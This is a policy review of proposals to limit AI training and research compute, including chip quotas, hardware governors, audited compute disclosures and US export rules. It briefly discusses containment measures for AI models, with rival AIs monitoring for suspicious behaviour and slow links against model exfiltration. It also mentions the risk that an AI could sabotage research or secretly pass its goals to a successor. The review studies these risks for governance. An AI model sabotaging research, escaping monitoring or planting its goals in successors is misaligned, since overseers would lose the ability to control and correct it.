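The contributors would have to agree on each run, since any of them could refuse to supply its chips. A member that left would take its quota back, which would slow the project but give that member no more chips than the treaty already allowed. The largest contributors could still get their way by threatening to leave. Pooling therefore suits a cap meant to stop one country from getting ahead. It helps less against dangerous AI, because the members could train a far larger model together than any of them could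 alone. Plan A includes tradable limits on compute, but their purpose is to hold economic growth to one doubling a year.

The third possibility is to give the project a higher cap. Companies might have to stop at 10^24 FLOP, for example, while the project could go to 10^25. Its managers could approve runs up to that level themselves but would need permission to exceed it. Plan A also lets the permitted level rise in steps, but it gives every company in a whitesite the same ceiling.

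Somebody would have to decide when to raise the project's cap. Finke, who studies the same problem for a limit that applies to everyone, recommends a fixed initial period and a new organisation, set up at the start, to specify the conditions for safe development. Governments could also appoint a council of experts to judge whether the conditions had been met. Governments might disagree with the council, and Finke warns that anyone with money at stake will try to satisfy the conditions regardless of what the conditions are for. But if the council were separate from the project, its members would at least not be approving their own experiments.

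Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving, because that is the fastest anyone has built a data centre for the largest models. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members could withdraw and return to the race in time to stay ahead of it. The version of Miotti's treaty posted online requires six months. MIRI would require a year, during which a departing country must give up its large clusters, to stop it from returning to the race. A short notice period is riskier with a joint project, because a departing country might take the project's methods with it and its former partners would have little time to respond.

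### If it is too dangerous for a company

The online commenter who objected to exempting a consortium from Miotti's treaty also argued that the exemption is unjustified whether the limit is low or high. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own purposes, and there is no good reason to let only a consortium do so. If the limit is high enough that exceeding it may be dangerous, the consortium should not exceed it either.

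The dilemma is weaker when the limit includes a margin of safety. A limit of 10^24 FLOP has such a margin, since GPT-4 exceeded it and caused no catastrophe. A single closely watched project could probably go somewhat above that limit without much danger, even if it would be reckless to let every company do so. But this only justifies a modestly higher cap for the project. MAGIC is meant to build AGI eventually, and at that point its defenders have to show that the same model would be less dangerous if MAGIC controlled it than if a company did.

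Hausenloy and colleagues rely partly on security measures such as guards, isolated networks and background checks. These would make it harder for criminals or hostile states to steal a powerful model, but would do much less to give the model the goals its makers intend. Plan A's precautions are aimed more directly at the AI. Data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from rival companies would monitor for suspicious behaviour. Astral Codex Ten accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, and the plan calls for a pause before building one for that reason. Some readers think the pause would come too late. *introduction for and reactions to plan a* includes the objection that a million digital copies of a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann would already be too much for any political order.

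Another reply is that openness allows better oversight. In Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports Plan A's rule that anyone may see almost anything an AI researcher sees. Outsiders, including experts at competing companies, could then spot a dangerous practice without having to guess in advance what to ask about. MAGIC could not offer this, because its security depends on keeping most people out. Inspectors and world leaders would supervise it, but few independent scientists could tell them if the project's evidence was poor. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. Plan A gets better scrutiny by publishing its algorithms, but this also helps hidden projects and gives China the methods of American companies.

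The best argument for an exemption is that a project without competitors can stop without being overtaken. A company that pauses for a year to examine a worrying result may lose its business to one that doesn't. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes start again with a different design. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at top speed, and if he is right, it matters who builds it.

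Even a joint project would be under some time pressure. A Plan A contributor, writing on Astral Codex Ten, gives three reasons not to wait too long: the agreement may collapse, somebody may be training dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, and better technology will eventually put such AI within reach of ordinary laboratories. He points out that the New START nuclear treaty lapsed in 2026 and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Given these risks, a joint project has perhaps ten or twenty years in which to work, much longer than a company has.

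Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, which is more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues already find unacceptable. He argues that every alternative is worse. That is a good argument against continuing the race, but a lasting halt might be less risky than either the race or Plan A. The AI Futures Project has conceded to critics that a longer halt, which it calls Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A". The case for letting a joint project go ahead therefore depends largely on how long governments could keep everyone stopped. If they could do it for fifty years, there would be little reason to accept a 15% risk in the 2030s. But if the halt would collapse after ten years, the race would resume with better chips and methods, and it would have been safer to spend those years on careful, supervised development.

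## A higher ceiling with licensed training below it

MIRI's draft and Miotti's treaty would both stop companies from training another model as large as GPT-4. Aguirre (2023) argued for a higher limit in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In 2025 he expanded the essay into *Keep the Future Human*, which would let companies train models using up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He would also limit anyone running a finished AI system to 10^20 FLOP/s.

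Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning that they act with little supervision, handle a wide range of tasks, and match or beat human experts. AlphaFold is highly capable and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. GPT-4 is general but falls short of expert level and does little by itself. Aguirre calls AI that avoids combining all three traits "Tool AI", and expects it to provide most of what people want from AI, though cures for some diseases would take longer. Many such tools are far below his compute limits. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that GPT-4 did.

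His main concern is absolute danger. Like Scher, he thinks a country would gain nothing by winning a race to superintelligence. He also worries that AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and he considers the same ceiling the first remedy for that.

### Why there are two limits

The training limit restricts how capable a model can become before anyone uses it. But a company that had reached that limit could keep improving a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3, by running it on more chips. The limit on running speed is meant to prevent this, and also to stop systems from working so much faster than people that people can't supervise them.

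About 100,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a company would need 250,000 of them to reach that speed. A company training on 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation would reach the 10^27 FLOP limit in nine or ten months.

How much a model can do under the speed limit depends on its efficiency. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test where a competent person might take 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. To keep up with that person, o3 would have needed roughly the whole 10^20 FLOP/s. He estimates that Llama 405B, a model comparable to GPT-4, needs only about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s to run at the pace of human thought, so a company could run more than 300,000 copies at once within the limit. The limit therefore does little to keep a large group of efficient models from outpacing their human supervisors.

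Aguirre's 2023 essay used much lower limits in its worked example, with 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running, which is the speed of about ten H100s. That speed limit would have slowed o3 to about one ten-thousandth of human speed on those puzzles.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out what counts towards the limits. An inspector would start from an AI's output and trace back every computation that could have changed it, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any other model that contributed. The tracing would stop where a person had significantly changed the input. If a developer trained three models at 5 × 10^26 FLOP each and used their outputs to teach a fourth, the fourth would count as at least 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and break the limit. This method is stricter than the European Commission's, which leaves out the training of a parent model in distillation.

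For running speed, the same definition would treat copies that exchange messages as one system, but not copies that serve unrelated customers. The appendixes also include an approximation, the total speed of the cluster, which would count every customer's conversations. A regulator would have to choose between the two, because a popular chatbot might exceed the limit under the approximation but fall far below it under the definition.

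### From a request to an enforced limit

The plan would begin with the US executive branch asking companies, on grounds of national security, not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Aguirre expects most of them to comply even without a clear means of enforcement. The United States would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused.

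President Trump seems unlikely to make such a request. When an interviewer asked him in April 2026 whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he answered "there should be," according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). But by September he was arguing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*.

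Within about a year of the request, the United States would introduce licensing. Developers would register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers would add controls to their hardware. Any closely connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor, by default the company that sold the chips, would report the total computation to a US agency, which would compare it with the register to look for large undeclared runs.

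The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Members would impose the same hardware rules on their own manufacturers. They would restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stayed out, and offer technical help to those that joined.

In the last stage, the chips would also report directly to the international agency. The agency and its members would agree on limits that were legally binding in every member country, and the agency could enforce them by refusing permission for more computation. The 10^27 ceiling would therefore become binding worldwide only at this stage. Until then, the United States would be asking other countries to observe it, with increasingly good measurements of who was complying.

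Nobody, including a joint project, could exceed either limit until countries agreed to raise it. Aguirre says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan to put all frontier development under one international body, but he thinks it would take even more political will.

### How the chips would enforce it

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* explains why chips are easier to control than uranium. A chip can hold a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot read. It can use the key to sign messages, and it can refuse to work without a valid instruction from its governor. Phones that lock themselves after a theft use similar technology. Aguirre describes three main ways to apply it:

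- **Approved connections.** Each chip has a list of the other chips it may connect to and refuses all others. The lists therefore limit how many chips can train a model together. If they divided a company's chips into separate groups of 10,000 H100s, one group would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.
- **Metered use.** The governor licenses a fixed amount of computation, and the chip stops when it has used it up. If the instalments are small, the governor can switch a system off within a short time by not renewing the licence.
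- **Speed limits.** The governor limits how fast a model may run, either by keeping the group of connected chips small or by requiring a minimum delay between successive computations.

A governor could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond cannot be more than 150 kilometres away.

Several governors could share control of a data centre. If a licence needed signatures from four of five governors, any two could shut the data centre down by refusing to sign. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, such a system would resemble nationalising computing power. He prefers that to a government taking over the most powerful AI itself.

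He says that existing chips already have the hardware for a first version, and that manufacturers could add many of the controls through software updates. More robust controls would need new generations of chips. His comparison with phones is only partly encouraging, because a phone thief rarely has an advanced laboratory, while a government that wanted to break the agreement could spend years trying to defeat the locks on chips it holds.

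Under a newer proposal, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make "inference-only" chips for perhaps ten years. These could run existing models efficiently but would be useless in practice for training new ones. The proposal comes from a working paper that William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, published with colleagues in October 2026 and describe in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A government would find it harder to cheat with these chips than with chips that need only a forged licence to train models, but the training chips already in data centres would remain. The scheme would not by itself limit how fast AI runs.

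### Rules below the ceiling

Aguirre calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool". He thinks it can probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but that unless it is quite low it is unlikely to stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. Below the ceiling he therefore relies on licensing and liability. His rules become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties:

| System | Before training | Before release |
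|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case with guarantees, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

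A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level. The developer has to make the case, and national authorities decide whether to accept it.

Developers and hosts of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, so someone harmed by such a system would not have to prove that the developer or host was at fault. Every company in the supply chain could be liable for the whole harm, and the companies would have to settle among themselves how much each pays. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

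A developer could return to ordinary liability, where the injured person must show fault, by proving that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe. It could also qualify by providing credible estimates that its compute was below a threshold. That threshold would be at most a tenth of the caps, so it could be as high as 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. This would leave a gap if better methods made it possible to build autonomous AGI with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the developer could escape strict liability based on compute alone, although it would still need a licence.

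Aguirre puts liability first because legislators could enact it before regulators had written detailed standards. He hopes most companies would then wait to build AGI until they could show it was safe. In September 2026 he was still arguing for prior approval, telling Scripps News that developers should have to show "someone who can say no" that they can control an AI system before they build it.

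### Whether the ceiling is too high

When Aguirre proposed the 10^27 FLOP limit in March 2025, no model had been trained with that much compute. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit, and he estimated that other mid-2024 models were within a factor of a few of GPT-4. No public estimate appears to exist for the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them exceeds the limit. If one does, Aguirre's rules as written would take it off the market, because they prohibit release as well as training.

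A ceiling that high may already permit dangerous systems, and it will permit more of them as training methods improve. In an earlier essay, Aguirre suggested that about 10^25 FLOP might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them, and his ceiling is now a hundred times higher. He also cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that if the compute needed for the most capable systems fell as quickly, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Scher and colleagues start with a much lower limit partly for this reason.

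Aguirre replies that the international agency could lower the limits to make up for better methods, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. Governments could cut the training ceiling a hundredfold without restricting home computers, because the best consumer graphics card when he wrote would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

But members would have to lower the ceiling before anyone trained the dangerous model, and they might have only forecasts to base that decision on. Aguirre warns that a system is extremely hard to withdraw once people are using it, and that building systems first and judging their safety afterwards is "a dangerous road". Companies with products just under the ceiling would also have good reason to oppose a cut. The limits in Aguirre's own examples went up between 2023 and 2025, as developers built more demanding systems.

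## Slowing companies by limiting how they use their own compute

Aguirre's ceiling limits the size of a training run, but a company could still use the rest of its compute to look for better training methods. Several proposals from 2026 therefore limit the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable.

These proposals respond to a demand from within the industry. In late July 2026, employees of American AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had over 1,000 signatures by early August (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*) and later more than 1,300, with signatories from every US frontier company (Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). OpenAI and Anthropic posted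 messages supporting it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that the industry might have to slow down.

Fist and Khan take the letter to imply that companies are close to fully automating their research and development (R&D), that this would be dangerous, and that governments should be able to slow it down. The letter called for the means to do this but left open what to slow and by how much.

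### Why research compute

A month before the letter, a forum post called *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* argued that taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training would each have serious drawbacks if used alone. A ban on data centres, for example, restricts a hospital's use of AI as much as a laboratory's experiments. The post favoured a hard cap on each company's total R&D compute, with a tax below the cap that rises as the company uses more, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop.

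Limiting only training runs has another drawback. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited for permission to train, creating what he calls a "software overhang". When the government approved a run, the company could apply all these methods at once, and capabilities might jump. China could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. A limit on research compute slows the discovery of new methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

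Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy group that favours a conditional version. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and staff into safety work or getting existing AI to more users. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are still not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulate badly. Lifland, by contrast, wants companies to begin as soon as possible.

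### Four options for an American rule

The AI Futures Project's Plan A begins with an agreement between the United States and China. In August 2026 the group published some measures that the United States could take first. Lifland and colleagues had spent less than a week on them and called them tentative. They offer four options:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their best models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on serving customers.
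- **Minimum shares.** Each company would spend at least 70% of its compute, for example, on running models for customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes.
- **Older models for research.** A company could use a model in its AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since the model finished training.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger that each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

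The group would start with the simplest measure and work towards the harder ones, choosing either the minimum shares or the rule about older models. It sees the pause as a stopgap.

Under the minimum shares, auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. If a company used its safety allowance to make its models more capable, its competitors would get the improvement too, and outsiders could see what it had done. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

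Lifland and colleagues would ideally use the limit on risk, because it rewards companies for whatever makes AI safer. Companies might agree to use methods that were ten times less efficient if those methods lowered everyone's assessed risk. But assessors would have to estimate the probability of something nobody has observed, and a malicious or incompetent government could abuse that discretion. The example limit of 1% a month is also permissive. A company that reached it every month would create about an 11% risk over a year, slightly more than the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues find unacceptable.

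Lifland and colleagues believe the government could require some form of pacing immediately, with almost no preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, and thought a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. The commenter pointed out that no federal statute mentions compute allocation, that the Supreme Court has refused to let the president use emergency economic powers to impose peacetime tariffs, and that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. Blog comments are not legal opinions, but the objection is serious because the plan is supposed to work within months.

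### A delay before new models do research

The nine-month rule would slow the feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next, because the AI doing the research would always be at least nine months old. It would also postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or secretly give its successor its own goals. The rule restricts only research, so a company's customers might be using a newer model than its scientists.

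One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that it is hard to say when training ends. If a company keeps adjusting a model after releasing it, a regulator has to decide which adjustments restart the nine months. The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without the practical experience that shows whether a model is aligned.

Enforcement is also difficult because an inspector has to know what every chip is doing. According to Lifland, the inspector must confirm that no internal work uses a restricted model, and that the company isn't bringing in research done by the version it sells to the public or using a competitor's newer model instead. These checks don't help if the company has chips that the inspector doesn't know about, so even a rule that doesn't mention compute requires a full account of the company's compute.

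### Verified compute disclosures

Lifland argues that almost every plan for pacing, apart from switching off the chips, needs such an account, because someone could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored hardware. He proposes verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), regular reports of what a company used its compute for, checked by an independent auditor. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a four-step procedure for producing them, and Dean and Larsen's website of the same name gives the details.

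**Logging.** The company keeps a database of every job its chips run and records each job's size in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). The record shows who started the job, when it ran and on what kind of chip. For research, it also includes the code and data. For a model answering questions, it includes which model was running, how much text it processed and whether the company will later train on the result. If an AI agent started the job, the record identifies the agent. The record also includes transcripts, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep them.

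**Classification.** The company converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, experimenting with methods, preparing data, and using AI internally for any of these. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for instance because it was broken or kept as a spare.

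**Publication.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work. Projects that used more compute are more likely to be selected. If a capabilities project disguised as other work used 10% of the compute in this group, it would have about a 96% chance of appearing in a given report. At 1%, the chance would be only 26%, but the project would almost certainly appear at least once over a year of reports. Readers would still have to recognise it from the description.

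Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel where false statements can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California AI law, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They hope liability would make executives check their staff's figures more carefully.

**Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland says this requires confirming both that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it claims and that it has no other compute. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic procedure would fail against a company determined to cheat, but they claim that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even then.

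How good that is depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% on capabilities might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reported. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be below 16%. Either way, the 6% is a design estimate and would need testing with auditors and companies that were really trying to outwit each other.

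Auditors also need a right of access. METR has had access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that this was voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it. A company might cooperate while the findings did not harm it and stop when an audit threatened its next training run. Another commenter contrasted this with banking, where examiners have access by law and can arrive unannounced.

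### The 15% cap

The disclosures alone would not slow anyone down. Larsen and Dean therefore propose moving compute out of capabilities work, and they estimate the effect of capping it at 15%. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary company before and after a somewhat milder change, to 20%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
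| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| R&D that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows both count as capabilities work, so the company starts at 66%. To meet a 15% cap, it would have to cut that work by more than three-quarters. It could keep all its chips and sell much more of its service than before.

The cap is looser than the minimum shares from August, which left 5% for everything other than serving customers and published safety research. The imaginary company's idle chips alone are 7%, so a regulator using those minimums would have to exclude idle chips from the total. Lifland used a 10% cap as an example a week before Larsen and Dean published theirs.

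Pushing companies to serve more customers could spread existing AI faster, which IFP wants. But *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* expresses concern that heavier use of powerful AI would put people out of work faster, and it proposes taxing the use of such systems to control the pace. That tax is hard to reconcile with a rule that pushes companies to serve more customers.

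The AI Futures Project wants to reduce existential risk, and a percentage cap does little to limit one company's power relative to another's. A company with five times as many chips as another would still be allowed to use five times as many for capabilities work. The cap would also suit a joint international project poorly. A research-only laboratory might have no customers, so unless governments exempted it, it would have to use at least 85% of its compute for safety work or leave chips idle.

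### How much time it would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A related calculation, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what would happen if a company's R&D compute fell tenfold.

In this model, capability depends on E, the total effective compute that has gone into a company's best AI. E grows each year by T × S, where T is the FLOP the company uses for training that year and S is the efficiency of its methods. Cutting T tenfold makes E grow ten times more slowly at first. But the company keeps the AI it already has, and its researchers continue to improve S, so E's growth regains some of its lost speed.

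How much comes back depends on the research. Suppose that cutting compute by a factor c reduces research effort by a factor c^a, and that the difficulty of finding further improvements rises in proportion to S^b. Once the initial shock has passed, progress is slower by a factor of

N = c^((a + b) / (1 + b))

If b is close to zero, good ideas hardly run out, and progress slows only as much as research effort falls. If b is very large, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress tenfold, because a company with less compute needs better methods to reach the same capability, and methods get harder to improve as they get better.

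In the simulations, a tenfold cut in compute slowed progress by a median factor of about six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now. The estimate of how much research depends on compute came from a poll of AI researchers. The model also treats progress as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes have to start again from nothing. Restarting would take longer with less compute, so a real cut might slow progress somewhat more than the simulations suggest.

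The imaginary company's cut from 66% to 15% is a factor of 4.4. If the same relationship holds, its progress would be about three times slower, so six months of research would take about nineteen, a delay of just over a year. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, but the calculation assumes that total compute stops growing when the cap begins. The delay would be shorter if companies kept adding chips, or if the critical stretch of research would have taken only three months without the cap.

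ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US could give up a large share of its compute and lose less of its lead than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. This is reassuring for an American official worried about China, but it also means that such a drastic cut would delay AI progress by only about a year.

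Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place, either Plan A or MIRI's halt. The schedule would be tight, because the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Larsen and Dean also say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

Other evidence from November 2026 suggests that the starting date matters a lot. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI capable of fully automating AI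 research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If it arrived early in the year, a cap that began in January would slow little of the work leading up to it.

### Telling safety work from capabilities work

Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This prevents a company from relabelling its ordinary research as safety. But much useful safety research has both effects. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, so the company would have to fit that work into its 15% with its other capabilities work. It might well drop the safety project and keep one that earned more money.

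A looser definition would protect such projects but give companies more room to label projects to their advantage. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They think this is tolerable as long as nobody can make large gains in capability with compute from the other categories. That standard is reasonable, but to apply it an auditor has to judge what a project is likely to lead to, and the results often surprise even the researchers.

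The August plan avoids the judgement by requiring publication, but everyone could then use the published improvements, including hidden projects and foreign governments. A company that published something valuable would lose its advantage, but the world would still have more capable AI sooner. Auditors could combine the two approaches by applying the strict definition to secret research and letting a company count borderline safety work outside the cap if it published the results, with exceptions for findings that were dangerous to share.

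### Compute outside the accounts

A company's accounts can be accurate and still miss research done on someone else's chips. Larsen and Dean worry most about outside compute and misclassified research, because a company could exploit either without telling an outright lie. They would make each company state in its reports that it was neither using outside compute for research nor misclassifying research. If that statement proved false, regulators could punish the company for it without having to prove that it had broken the spirit of the cap.

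A promise of this kind is more useful when someone can check it. Companies that rent out chips know who their large customers are, so auditors could compare rental records with what AI companies report. The chip registers in MIRI's treaty and Plan A would also help, because without a register, an auditor inside one company has no independent figure for how much compute that company should have.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that verifying totals, such as the fraction of compute that goes to training, is enough. Larsen and Dean's procedure goes further by recording individual jobs. But the company writes those records, so the auditor has to establish that they match what the chips did. Between rival countries, the auditor could rely much less on liability or whistleblowers than within one country, so verifying the same percentages would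 require stronger technical checks.

### A fixed share of a growing total

A percentage cap lets capabilities work grow as fast as the company's stock of chips. If the imaginary company tripled its compute every year, 15% of the total would equal the amount it originally used for capabilities work after about 16 months, or a little over two years if its compute doubled every year instead. Better methods would meanwhile let it get more from each chip.

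The cap does remove one source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in October 2025 that AI companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their chips to it, even if they bought chips more slowly. A company already at its cap could not do this, so its capabilities budget could grow only as fast as its total compute.

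Whether that is enough depends on how AI progress responds to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this task length. A fixed-percentage limit cuts the amount of compute once and then lets it grow at the old rate, so the model implies that it would delay progress without permanently slowing it. The paper tests part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds the expected relationship between training compute and task length. The test doesn't show how much the search for better methods slows when researchers have fewer chips.

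The growing stock of chips is also a danger if the cap fails. Forethought's objection to the extra chips in Plan A applies here too, because the chips that serve customers can also run experiments. If a company went from using 15% of its compute for capabilities work back to using 66%, that work would almost immediately get 4.4 times as much compute. If the company's total compute had tripled in the meantime, it would have about 13 times as much for capabilities work as when the cap began.

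Regulators could lower the percentage as companies grew, which Lifland and colleagues' plan to adjust the minimum shares according to measured capabilities would allow. The hard cap in *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* applies to a company's total R&D compute, so it would not automatically rise when the company bought more chips. Regulators would still have to lower that cap over time to offset better methods. If the rule broke down, companies could also use the chips that serve customers for research, which only a limit on the number of chips would prevent.

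## Chip quotas for countries and companies in US export rules

The US government has written limits on chip numbers into its regulations, but only for chips used abroad. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set quotas for most of the world but let American companies buy as many chips as they wanted for use at home. No other plan to ration compute seems to have become an official rule.

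The rule took effect a week before President Biden left office, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The quotas never restricted anyone, so the rule is better evidence of how a government would design a quota than of how well one works.

BIS expected models trained on more than 10^26 operations to make it much easier to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and it feared that hostile states would steal such models or the chips to build them. It also held that national security required the United States to keep its technological lead. Delaying the spread of the largest clusters would serve both purposes, since governments would have time to study each generation of models before it could be built everywhere. But the rule did not limit what American companies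 could train in the United States, so it offered no protection if one of their own models was dangerous.

### Three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Every other country got a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of these countries at about 120.

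BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision.

Each country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, over the three years from 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached that total and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the quota, and a chip stopped counting once it was lost, broken or resold.

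Small orders needed no licence. One customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, about 1,700 H100s, as long as the shipments came directly from the exporter. BIS would count only licensed chips towards the national quota, so these orders fell outside it. Thirty unrelated customers could together have imported more in one year than their country's three-year quota.

A larger exception applied to companies that BIS had vetted and approved, which it called national validated end users. Each had its own quota in every country where it held an approval, and that quota rose over time:

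| Period | Limit per approved company in each country | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million TPP | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million TPP | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

These quotas did not count towards the national one either, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. Three of them together could have held 960,000 H100s there in 2027, about 19 times the basic national quota. The rule therefore capped how much compute in a country could belong to owners the United States had not approved, but not the country's total.

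### A year behind the largest clusters

Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* described a leaked draft of the rule, dated 10 December 2024, that set approved companies' quotas to keep authorised clusters in the middle group about 12 months, or one generation, behind the largest clusters that BIS expected anyone to build. The final rule kept this principle and the numbers for approved companies. BIS replaced the draft's country quota, which rose from 507 million TPP in 2025 to 1,020 million by 2027, with a single figure of 790 million.

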